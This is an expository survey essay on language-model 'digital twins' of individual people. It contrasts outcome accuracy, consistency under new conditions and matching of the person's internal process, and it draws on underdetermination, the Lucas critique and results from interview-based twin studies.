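# Behavioral prediction accuracy versus mechanistic fidelity when AI models specific individuals

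## Predicting a person and modeling how the person decides

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text and can then write answers and hold conversations. Since about 2022, researchers have used these models to stand in for people by filling in surveys as a given voter would, making the choices an experiment participant would make, or replying to messages in someone's style. A model that uses detailed information about one real person and tries to answer or act as that person would is usually called a digital twin. The term comes from engineering, where it means the counterpart of a physical system, as *TwinVoice* (2025) notes.

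Market researchers are interested in synthetic respondents because real surveys are slow and expensive and some groups are hard to reach. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites vendors that already sell panels of synthetic respondents on demand. One of them, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026.

What makes a twin good is less settled. A good twin might be one that gives the same answers as the person, one that keeps doing so when the question or the person's situation changes, or one that also reaches those answers the way the person does. The last is a much stronger claim and much harder to check.

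### How a language model comes to stand for a person

A language model's output depends on the text that precedes it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a model assigns a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas" after "Can you come", and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. The simplest way to use this dependence to make a model imitate someone is to put a description of the person, called a persona, in the prompt before the question.

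Personas vary widely in length. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the one-line example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man". *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the transcript of a two-hour interview, which averages about 6,500 words. In both cases the underlying model is the same for everyone, and only the text before the question changes.

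Some people's records are too long to fit in a prompt or mostly irrelevant to the question. Retrieval adds a search step to select what goes in the prompt. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 72,652 of one volunteer's private messages from about ten years. For each new question, the system found the five stored memories closest to it in meaning and added them to the prompt.

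Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen data, here the volunteer's own messages, so that its parameters pick up the person's habits. Asked about favorite movies and shows, the fine-tuned model replied, "I'm into mysteries and sci-fi. What about you?", which is short and in the volunteer's style. The retrieval system named *The Lord of the Rings*, a specific taste from the archive, but in blander phrasing. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, retrieval helped more with opinions and preferences, and combining them worked best. The study used one volunteer and a fairly small model, so it is best read as a case study.

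The term "fine-tuning" is also ambiguous, because the training data may come from the person being modeled or from thousands of other people. Centaur was fine-tuned in the second way, on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. It learned how people tend to behave in such tasks, but its only information about any one participant is what the prompt contains.

### A population, a type of person, and one individual

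Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 residents favor a charge on cars entering the center and 40 oppose it. One model predicts "favor" for a random 60 residents and "oppose" for the rest. It reproduces the town's overall split exactly, but on average it is right about only 52% of residents (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Another model predicts "favor" for everyone. It is right about 60 residents, but it wrongly depicts a town with no opponents.

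So a model can get better at predicting individuals while getting worse at matching the population. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, therefore score the two separately. They measure individual-level accuracy as the share of respondents whose answer the model matches, and population-level error as the distance between the simulated and real spread of answers (0 for the random model above, 0.4 for the uniform one). Across four tasks and eleven models, they found that performance on one measure can improve while performance on the other gets worse. The same problem arises with behavior over time. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026), a study of office routines, warns that a simulator may produce a realistic average day and still miss the individuals.

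A persona made of a few demographic facts describes a type, such as the rural pensioner or the strong Republican, that is narrower than the population but broader than an individual. Suchecki and Florès (2026) point out in *Answering the persona, not the person* that many people could share a real respondent's profile, and each would answer somewhat differently. Predicting the typical answer for the profile is therefore different from predicting this respondent's answer, even when the researcher copied the profile from the respondent's own form. Kinzinger and Hartmann add that a researcher can combine twins of individuals into any segment, but cannot break a segment's persona back down into individuals, because the persona never contained the information that would tell them apart.

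*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, uses "persona" for demographic groups, famous characters and profiles of individual users, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which of these a study is modeling.

A reply can seem human without seeming to come from a particular person. Guo and colleagues had people rank candidate replies, including the volunteer's real one, by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often, but five strangers who had only a basic profile did not.

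### Three standards for one answer

Dorota, an invented person, is 47 and drives a school bus. A survey asks her whether the city should charge cars to enter the center, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). She thinks of the traffic that makes her late every morning and is about to mark 5. Then she remembers her brother, a plumber who has to bring his van into the center, and marks 4. A language model with Dorota's persona in its prompt also outputs 4.

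*Outcome accuracy* compares the two answers. For scales like this one, a common score is

accuracy = 1 − |ŷ − y| / R

where y is the person's answer, ŷ is the model's, and R is the distance between the ends of the scale, here 4. The model's 4 scores 1. A 5 would have scored 0.75. Researchers average such scores over many questions and people, and often report the correlation across people as well, which shows whether the model places Dorota above neighbors who like the charge less. The two measures can part company. A model that outputs 4 for the whole street may score respectably on closeness, but it does not rank anyone.

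*Consistency out of distribution* is whether the model still matches the person when conditions differ from those it was built or trained on. If the city exempts tradespeople's vans, Dorota's reservation disappears and she marks 5. If her employer instead moves her to a route outside the city, the traffic no longer affects her and she drops to 3. If the model output 4 because bus drivers with her politics mostly agree, the exemption doesn't change that link, and the output may well stay at 4. Anthis and colleagues list this under "generalization", one of five challenges for simulations of people. Testing it requires Dorota's real answers under the new conditions rather than a researcher's guess about how she ought to change her mind.

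*Match of internal process* concerns whether the model arrived at 4 as Dorota did, by weighing her late mornings against her brother's van. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks with logarithmic scales are used to multiply. Sliding one along the other adds two lengths, and since log a + log b = log ab, the user can read off the product. This gives the correct answer, but by a different process from the one most people use to multiply.

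How a person decides matters for practical reasons. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) describes two pregnant women who miss an automated health call, one because she shares a phone with her household and the other because she distrusts the caller. A simulation that predicts both missed calls is correct about both women, but it doesn't help a health service decide whether to look for another channel or work on trust.

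### What "the same process" can mean

Claims that a model reasons like a person run together at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The easiest evidence to collect is a match between stated reasons, or reasoning fidelity. An interviewer asks Dorota why she marked 4, the model writes out its reasoning, and someone compares the two. Kim and Boggust propose a roughly similar standard, representational adequacy, which requires the model's reasoning to match what members of the simulated population would say in that situation. But this compares only reports. People have partial access to their own thinking and tend to present it in a good light. Models can write fluent reasons that have no causal connection to their answers, and researchers use the term faithfulness for whether the stated reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. The model might mention the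 plumber brother because he appears in the persona, while Dorota's party affiliation alone determines its answer. One check is to delete the brother from the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

Matching inferred mental states requires going beyond what Dorota says. A researcher infers from her words and behavior that she believes the charge would reduce traffic and that she feels protective of her brother, then checks whether the model has counterparts to these states and whether they change when they should. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that plausible output is a poor substitute for agents that hold beliefs and can revise them. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, focuses on feelings, training models to write a "chain-of-emotion", a short account of the emotions a stimulus evokes, before they respond. Nobody observes these states directly, so the model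 can only be compared with somebody's hypothesis about the person.

Mechanistic fidelity, the strictest of the three, concerns the computation that produces the answer. Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" for cases where a model's behavior looks human but its mechanism does not. Their examples include small language models that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. Zhao and colleagues, following the philosophers David Kaplan and Craver, require the variables in a model to correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables to correspond to its causal relations. A fairly abstract description can meet this requirement, so a model's circuits need not match neurons one for one. In Dorota's case, it would be enough for one part of the model to represent the traffic and another the van, with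 each part affecting the model's answer the way the traffic or the van affects hers.

### People's own inconsistency

If Dorota took the same survey again in two weeks, she might mark 5 even if her views had not changed. Suchecki and Florès give two explanations. In classical test theory, an observed answer is X = T + E, where T is a stable true score and E is an error that varies from one occasion to the next. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman instead treat an answer as an average over whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so Dorota would mark 5 on a morning when she did not think of her brother.

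People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so a model's wrong prediction may reflect only that inconsistency. Researchers therefore measure test-retest agreement by asking the same people the same questions twice. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) repeated 88 questions after about two weeks and kept each participant in the same experimental condition. By the accuracy formula above, participants' answers agreed with their earlier ones at 81.72% on average. Park and colleagues, who count only exact matches, found 79.5% agreement on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

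Many studies then divide the model's accuracy by how often the person repeats their own answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and people repeat themselves 80% of the time, the normalized score is 0.75. This score doesn't measure how much of the person the model has captured, because the model that answered "favor" for the whole town was also right 60% of the time and contained no information about any resident.

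A model's accuracy can exceed a person's test-retest agreement. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90% of the time, and dividing that by 82% gives a normalized score of 1.1. This is possible because a retest compares two noisy answers, while the model's prediction need not be noisy. No model can predict the noise itself, provided that the noise is unrelated to the predictions, a condition that *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) spells out.

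Inconsistency also varies from question to question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compared 68 questions from Toubia and colleagues' data and found that the questions people answer inconsistently also tend to be harder for the model, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Two twins tested on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, since the one with the better score may have had easier questions.

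### From silicon samples to twins of individuals

People tried to calculate human behavior long before language models existed, and for most of that history they focused on groups. Dahiya, who works for a company that simulates audiences, traces these attempts through Adolphe Quetelet's "average man" of 1835 and the Simulmatics Corporation, which from 1959 sorted American voters into types and predicted how each type would respond.

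Argyle and colleagues brought language models into this line of work. They took real participants in American election surveys and wrote a short first-person backstory for each, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." They then had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete the text, for instance by listing four words that describe a party's supporters. They called the result a silicon sample, and drew the backstories from a representative survey to correct for the unrepresentative mix of people who write on the internet. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes within human groups, and cautioned that it "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

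Park and colleagues later built simulations of 1,052 Americans who had been interviewed, and reported a first version of the work in 2024. Toubia and colleagues released survey records of 2,058 people so that others could build digital twins of them. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of one of the paper's authors chatted with the author and an AI imitation at the same time and guessed which was which.

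As models moved from simulating groups to simulating individuals, people drew stronger conclusions from a good score. A silicon sample only had to resemble a population, but an accurate twin can seem to capture how a person thinks, and therefore to be able to predict what they would do in a situation nobody has asked them about yet. It is an empirical question whether accuracy on a person's known answers supports either belief, and how much each use of a twin depends on those beliefs being true.

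## Why matching someone's choices does not reveal how they were made

Over 200 days, a woman drives to work on the 40 days when it rains and leaves her car at home on the other 160. In one model, she drives because she dislikes getting wet. In another, she drives to give a lift to a colleague, who asks for one only when it rains. Both models predict all 200 days correctly. Then the colleague moves away. The first model still predicts that she will drive to work whenever it rains, while the second predicts that she will no longer drive to work at all.

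Ten more years of the same record would not have shown which rule she follows, because the rain and the request always came together. Two other rules fit the record just as well. She might drive only when it is raining and the colleague asks, or she might drive when either is true.

| Kind of day | Days in the record | Rain model | Colleague model | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
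| Rain, colleague asks | 40 | drives | drives | drives | drives |
| Dry, no request | 160 | no | no | no | no |
| Rain, no request | 0 | drives | no | no | drives |
| Dry, colleague asks | 0 | no | drives | no | drives |

The record covers two of the four kinds of day. A rule can predict either choice on each of the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the record perfectly. The number grows quickly with more factors. If k yes-or-no factors might matter, there are 2^k possible situations, and if the record covers m of them, then 2^(2^k − m) rules reproduce it. With five factors and 20 of the 32 situations observed, that makes 2^12, or 4,096 rules. Anyone who knew the woman would dismiss most of them as silly, but only by relying on what they know about her and about people in general, since her driving record fits all of them. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this,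 where the evidence fits several explanations and so is not enough to choose between them.

A model can make accurate predictions without learning the true rule, even when that rule is simple and present in the data. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, describe AI models that other researchers trained on simulated orbits, all of which followed Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Serre and Pavlick compare this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well from a false account of how they move.

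### When the change is what the model has to predict

Companies and governments often want to simulate people to test a change before making it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that fits the past can fail at this task. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, was about the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy.

Take a much simplified economy in which

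unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent. Unemployment falls below 5% only when inflation is higher than people expected. For years people expect 2%, and an economist who fits a line to the data finds that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The line fits perfectly, and it seems to follow that the government could bring unemployment down to 3% by letting inflation rise to 6%. But if the government keeps inflation at 6%, people come to expect it, the term in brackets falls to zero, and unemployment goes back to 5%. The line described how people behaved under the old policy, and the new policy changed their behavior.

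A model of one person can fail in the same way. Suppose a shop discounts coffee every fourth week and a customer buys it only in those weeks. A twin fitted to her purchases predicts that she buys only at the discount price, so it predicts that she will stop buying coffee if the shop ends the discounts. But she may have held off in other weeks only because she knew that a discount was coming, in which case she will pay the full price once the discounts end.

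Lucas wanted economists to model what stays fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and to derive behavior from that. This helps only if the modeler has the preferences right. A wrong theory of why the customer waits could easily predict worse than the fitted rule. Many changes, such as a new packet design, also probably leave the rule intact. The critique is therefore a reason to check whether a particular change would disturb whatever produced the pattern, not a reason to reject every model fitted to past data.

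### The same answers by a different route

A model that gave the person's answer in every situation anyone could set up, including the ones where the colleague moves away or the discounts end, could still reach those answers differently. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's observed inputs and outputs. A strongly equivalent theory also gives the algorithm, the series of steps by which the person gets from input to output.

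The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* adds that strongly equivalent systems must share an architecture, the basic operations that make up their algorithms. A programmer could make a computer add 48 and 27 as a child does, by adding the units and carrying the one. The steps would match, but the computer would carry out each step with operations on binary numbers, which the child presumably does not use.

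Researchers have to decide how much of a person's decision process a model should match. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) quotes Pylyshyn's warning about the two extremes. With no restrictions, any program that gives the right outputs counts as a model of the person, while with every possible restriction, the only adequate model is another human being. Useful models lie between these extremes, at a level of detail that depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

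A crude process can give convincing answers. ELIZA, a program from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA rarely fooled anyone who set out to test it, which might suggest that a longer and tougher test would expose a crude process.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that passing a test of typed conversation is not enough to show that a machine is intelligent. The number of conversations two people can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so programmers could in principle list every one in which one party's replies all make sense, and store the list in a machine. Each time the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints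 the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything during that hour, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block suggests that the programmers would find the job easier if they imitated a specific person, such as his Aunt Bertha. They might work out her replies from a psychological theory of her. The result would be a digital twin that never gives a wrong answer, even to questions nobody has asked her, because those are on the list too. For at least an hour, it would meet the standards of outcome accuracy and consistency under new conditions, while doing nothing that resembles what happens in her head.

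Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If the questioner chose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, ten turns would require 1,000^10, or 10^30, stored conversations. A language model has far fewer parameters than that, so it has to reuse the same parts to compute its replies to new sentences. Block's example shows that perfect answers do not logically guarantee any particular process. It does not show that language models are lookup tables, and it leaves open how likely a given process is in a system of practical size.

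### What someone wants and how well they pursue it

Some uses of a twin, such as shopping or negotiating for someone, require information about what the person wants as well as predictions of what they will do. A man who orders takeaway every night may love it, or he may want to cook but keep forgetting to buy ingredients. Software that correctly predicts his next order could help him by placing it or by reminding him to go to the shop, but his orders alone aren't enough to determine which he would prefer.

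Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out people's goals from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what such methods can achieve when people do not always act in their own interest. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, the complete account of what the person does in each situation:

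p(R) = π

The task is to recover the planner p and the reward R from π, but many pairs give the same π. The woman who drives in the rain may want to stay dry and choose sensibly, she may want to get soaked and reliably pick the option that serves that aim worst, or she may have no preference and follow a fixed rule. The second kind of explanation exists for any person. If −p is a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p applied to −R gives the same π as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel.

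This problem is worse than the one with the rain and the colleague, which could have been settled by observing the right kind of day. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the woman would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to test. Even so, the observer can't tell from her behavior whether she likes being dry.

A preference for the simplest explanation may favor the absurd accounts over the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Adding two minus signs takes little code, so the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one. The account in which she wants nothing needs little more than a list of what she does, and every account has to contain at least that much information. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify details such as how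 far an irrelevant number sways the price a person will pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but they offer only informal arguments that the realistic account is more complex, and they label that part a conjecture.

People work out each other's wishes fairly well in everyday life. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. They say nobody could have derived all of these from behavior alone. A developer can build similar assumptions into a model, for example that people seldom work steadily against their own aims. This is sensible for most people, but it comes from the developer, and a high accuracy score is no evidence that it holds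 for this particular man and his takeaway orders.

### Reasons that leave no trace in the record

In the cases so far, the person's actions were at least visible. Kim and Boggust, who gave the example of two pregnant women missing the same health call for different reasons, list several ways a record of actions can hide what matters to a social scientist.

One problem is called "missing actions." A man considers joining a protest but stays at home because he worries that his employer will punish him. His neighbor also stays at home, but never thought of going. A dataset of protesters contains neither of them, and a simulation that keeps both at home predicts both choices correctly. Yet stronger legal protection for employees might lead the first man to join the protest and would have no effect on his neighbor.

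People can take the same visible action for different reasons. A junior employee might endorse a strategy because disagreeing feels dangerous, while a senior colleague endorses it because she finds it convincing. The same concern can also lead to different actions. Kim and Boggust cite research in which worries about privacy led some teenagers to withdraw from social media and others to overshare.

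When researchers count how many people behave a certain way, the total can stay the same while the mix of reasons behind it changes. Suppose that 60 of 100 teenagers on a platform post nothing in each of two years. In the first year, 40 of the 60 are bored and 20 are afraid of being judged. In the second, 20 are bored and 40 are afraid. A model that predicts 60 silent teenagers is correct both times. But a setting that limits who can see a post could help twice as many of them in the second year, and researchers couldn't learn this from the posting rate alone.

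Kim and Boggust want researchers to keep the scenario, the reasoning and the action together in order to catch such differences. In their main example, a teenager thinks about posting that she has had a bad day, reflects that two of her friends are likely to share screenshots, and deletes the draft. They call a simulation representationally adequate if it preserves the distinctions in reasoning that a particular claim depends on. The same simulation might be adequate for studying whether teenagers hold back from posting because they fear their posts will be passed on, but useless for studying addiction to the platform.

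Kim and Boggust's practical rule is that the evidence should match the claim. Matching behavior is enough to support "Teens post less," because that claim is only about behavior. To claim that teenagers hold back because of risk rather than lack of interest, a researcher also needs evidence about their reasoning. Kim and Boggust accept judging a simulation by behavior alone if it is used only for prediction.

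The rule is sound but difficult to follow, and Kim and Boggust present measuring representational adequacy as an open problem. Representational adequacy compares only stated reasons, and the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it made its choices. A simulation could therefore meet their standard and still be only weakly equivalent to the people it represents, giving the same answers through a different process.

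Some researchers see a model perform as people do, infer that it works as people do, and then explain its outputs with the psychological theory that explains human behavior. Da Pelo and colleagues call this the ascription fallacy, a term from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, and compare such models to airplanes, which fly without using a bird's mechanisms.

Critics of Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, object to treating a match with human choices as proof that the model works the way a person does. Part of their argument applies to any digital twin trained on human choices. The training rewards a model for matching those choices by whatever means it finds, so a close match is to be expected whether or not the process is human. The critics are also cautious about studies that find a resemblance between a model's internal activity and brain scans, because the two might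 resemble each other only in responding to the same task. None of this shows that a given model works differently from a person.

### The case for judging models by their predictions

In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts what it is meant to predict, and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection in themselves. He gave the example of an expert billiards player. A theory that assumes the player knows the equations of motion, judges angles exactly and does the calculations instantly will predict his shots very well, even though he does none of this. In the same way, Friedman argued, economists may assume that firms act as if they calculated how to maximize their profits.

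Friedman acknowledged underdetermination, writing that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too. He suggested choosing among them by simplicity and fruitfulness. The rain model can also fail by his standard. If its user needs to know what will happen after the colleague leaves, the model has to predict that too, and it may get it wrong. The disagreement between Friedman and his critics is about models that predict equally well in every case anyone cares about. Friedman would have no objection to such a model. A psychologist still might, because she wants to know how the player aims, and because the equations don't predict how he will play when he is tired.

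Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue that psychologists have built intricate theories of mental mechanisms but seldom checked whether these theories predict anything. In one of their examples, a researcher has 50 participants and 20 unrelated predictors, each of which correlates only 0.1 with the outcome. A standard regression will appear, on average, to explain 45% of the variation among those 50 people, but the same equation explains only about 2% when applied to new people. The difference is due to overfitting, which means that the regression fitted chance patterns in the original sample.

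Overfitting also explains why a less realistic model can predict better. On average, a model's squared error on new cases is

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a model's predictions would be off on average if a researcher fit it to many different samples, and variance is how much those predictions would change from sample to sample. A realistic model with many parameters tends to have little bias, but its variance can be large when data is limited. A cruder model has more bias but less variance. This tradeoff matters when modeling a specific person because data on any one person is limited. The model that best describes how someone decides may need more records of their past choices than anyone has, and without that data a cruder model may predict their choices better.

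Yarkoni and Westfall expect prediction to help explanation in the long run. For example, researchers can remove one group of predictors at a time and see how much accuracy drops. In a study of teenage binge drinking that Yarkoni and Westfall describe, personal history was far more useful than biological measures. But they also report that very different models often predict about equally well while suggesting different interpretations, which they see as a reason to be skeptical of any one interpretation.

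In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns against forgetting the trade-off between prediction and explanation. Developers often make predictive models deliberately biased and unrealistic to prevent overfitting, and a researcher who reads such a model as an account of causes will draw distorted conclusions. This warning is compatible with most of what Yarkoni and Westfall say. A team can reasonably choose the cruder model because it forecasts better, as long as nobody later presents its parameters as facts about the person.

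Block argues that a process need not be human to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He objects to the lookup table because its particular process is too poor, but he leaves room for many good ones. Whether a twin needs to think like the person it models depends on its purpose. A shop that only needs to know how much coffee to order has no reason to prefer a twin that thinks like its customer to a Martian one that forecasts equally well. A psychologist who wants to know how the customer decides does have a reason, because the Martian twin decides in a different way.

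### How far better tests can narrow the candidates

In the driving example, the researcher could learn more about which rule the woman follows from two well-chosen days than from the whole 200-day record. One should be a rainy day when the colleague doesn't ask for a lift, and the other a dry day when the colleague does. As the table shows, each of the four rules predicts a different pair of choices for those days. If the woman sometimes drives on a whim instead of following her rule, the researcher needs several days of each kind.

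Pylyshyn uses the same strategy to find out where a pattern comes from. He imagines a box that sends out single and double electrical pulses. The double pulse normally comes before the single one, except after a certain longer signal, when the order is reversed. An engineer could easily build a machine that reproduces this pattern but would learn nothing about the box, which is transmitting English words in Morse code. A single pulse is E, a double pulse is I, the longer signal is C, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". When the box transmits French or German words, the pattern disappears although the wiring is the same, which shows that the pattern came from the words.

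In a well-known experiment, participants memorized a map and then mentally scanned it. They took longer to reach places that were farther away, and many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in something like space. When Pylyshyn and his colleagues instead asked participants to imagine a light going off at one place and coming on at another, the effect of distance disappeared. Pylyshyn argued that participants in the original task had been acting out what they knew about scanning a real map. A digital twin that reproduced the original delays would have matched the participants' behavior without showing which explanation was right.

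Timing can also distinguish processes that give identical answers. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorized a short list of letters, saw a single letter and pressed a button to show whether it was on the list. Any competent program can give the same answers. But if people check a list of n letters one at a time and stop when they find a match, they need (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the letter is on the list and n when it is not. As the list gets longer, response times should rise half as fast for letters on the list as for letters that are not. Sternberg found that both rose at the same rate, which suggests that people go through the whole list even after finding the letter. Pylyshyn adds that some disagreement about this persists.

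Mistakes can also help show how people reach their answers. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes an experiment in which people who saw letters briefly mistook E for F more often than F for E, as expected if they build up a letter from its strokes and sometimes miss one. A model that made the same number of errors but spread them evenly over the alphabet would be as accurate as people but would probably use a different process.

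The most detailed evidence of how someone reached an answer comes from the steps along the way. In the classic example, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modeled one participant, who thought aloud while solving a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. They mapped the recording as 238 states of knowledge, inferred 14 rules for moving between them, and wrote a program that used those rules. According to the textbook chapter, the program accounted for about 80% of the participant's map. This goes much further than matching the solution, which is the same for everyone who solves the puzzle. But Newell and Simon derived the rules from the same recording, so Yarkoni and Westfall's warning about overfitting applies. The method is also best suited to slow, deliberate tasks in which people can say what they are doing.

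All of this evidence rests on assumptions. Response times, for example, indicate the number of mental steps only if more steps take more time. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence can decide between algorithms only if a form of type physicalism is true, the view that each kind of mental process corresponds to a kind of physical process. Otherwise the same mental step might run quickly on one occasion and slowly on another, and response times would not measure the number of steps. Most experimental psychologists accept such assumptions and look for several kinds of evidence that agree. That seems reasonable, though agreement makes a proposed process more probable without proving it.

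A test can also distinguish only between explanations that someone has thought of. Suppose the woman actually drives because her usual bus is too crowded when it rains. She takes the car on a rainy day without a request and leaves it at home on a dry day with a request. The rain model predicts both results, so the researcher would accept it with some confidence. But if the city added enough buses to relieve the crowding, she would stop driving in the rain, and the model's predictions would be wrong.

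## Surveys and experiments that compare people with their digital twins

Few studies of digital twins use response times or recordings of people thinking aloud. In most, researchers ask a person and that person's twin the same questions and check how well the answers match. But the two most common scores for measuring the match can rank two models in opposite orders.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate their trust in banks from 1 to 7 and answer 5, 6 and 7. One model predicts 6 for all three, and another predicts 3, 4 and 5. Accuracy for a group is the average of the individual scores, 1 − |ŷ − y| / R, where ŷ is the predicted answer, y is the actual answer and R is the range of the scale, here 6. The first model misses by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 2/3, so it scores 1 − 0.667/6, or 0.889. The second misses by 2 every time and scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.667. The first model is more accurate even though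 it predicts no differences between the three people.

Correlation across people measures whether a model can tell them apart:

r = Σ(ŷ − m̂)(y − m) / √(Σ(ŷ − m̂)² × Σ(y − m)²)

where m is the average answer and m̂ is the average prediction. The predictions 3, 4 and 5 lie one below, exactly at and one above their average, just as the real answers do, so r = 2/√(2 × 2) = 1, the highest possible value. The model that predicts 6 for everyone never departs from its own average, so the formula gives 0/0 and there is no correlation to report. A bank that wants to find its least trusting customers should use the model that predicts 3, 4 and 5. If it wants to know how much its customers trust it overall, that model would badly mislead it.

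Random guesses also score misleadingly high on accuracy. If someone's answer is 6, a random guess from 1 to 7 misses by about 2.3 points on average and scores 0.62. If the answer is 4, a random guess scores 0.71, because it can't miss by more than 3 points. An accuracy of 0.7 may therefore be no better than guessing. Some researchers count only exact matches, which gives lower scores, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

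### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas to make the group resemble the population. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering life history, work, health, money and politics, and added about 80 follow-up questions. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Each participant's twin had the whole interview transcript in its prompt.

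In its best-known result, the 2024 version of the study described the twins as 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. This score is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' survey answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Random guessing would have matched about 27%, a ratio of 0.33. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a ratio of 0.71, which was 0.14 lower than that of twins based on the two-hour interview.

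In November 2026 the team published a heavily revised version that replaces those figures. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers also removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to questions in the interview, leaving 150. They added twins given the person's other survey answers, but never the answers they had to predict.

| What the model had to go on | Survey answers matched | Personality error (1–5 scale) | Economic games error (0–1 scale) |
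|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 35.2% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the survey, giving twins both people's interviews and their other survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between demographic twins and people's own test-retest agreement. Interviews helped more with questions about background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers helped more with attitudes.

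The team then fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' data and tested it on the others. It reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers, but 62.2% when trained the same way with demographic facts alone, so most of the benefit depended on knowing more about the individual. However, this model has to learn from other people's answers to the same questions it will predict, so somebody has to run the survey first.

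On the same 150 questions, GPT-4o's digital twins matched 56.2% of people's answers when given demographic facts and 68.3% when given interviews and survey answers. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, scored a little over four points higher in both cases, so the more detailed information raised accuracy by about 12 points with either model.

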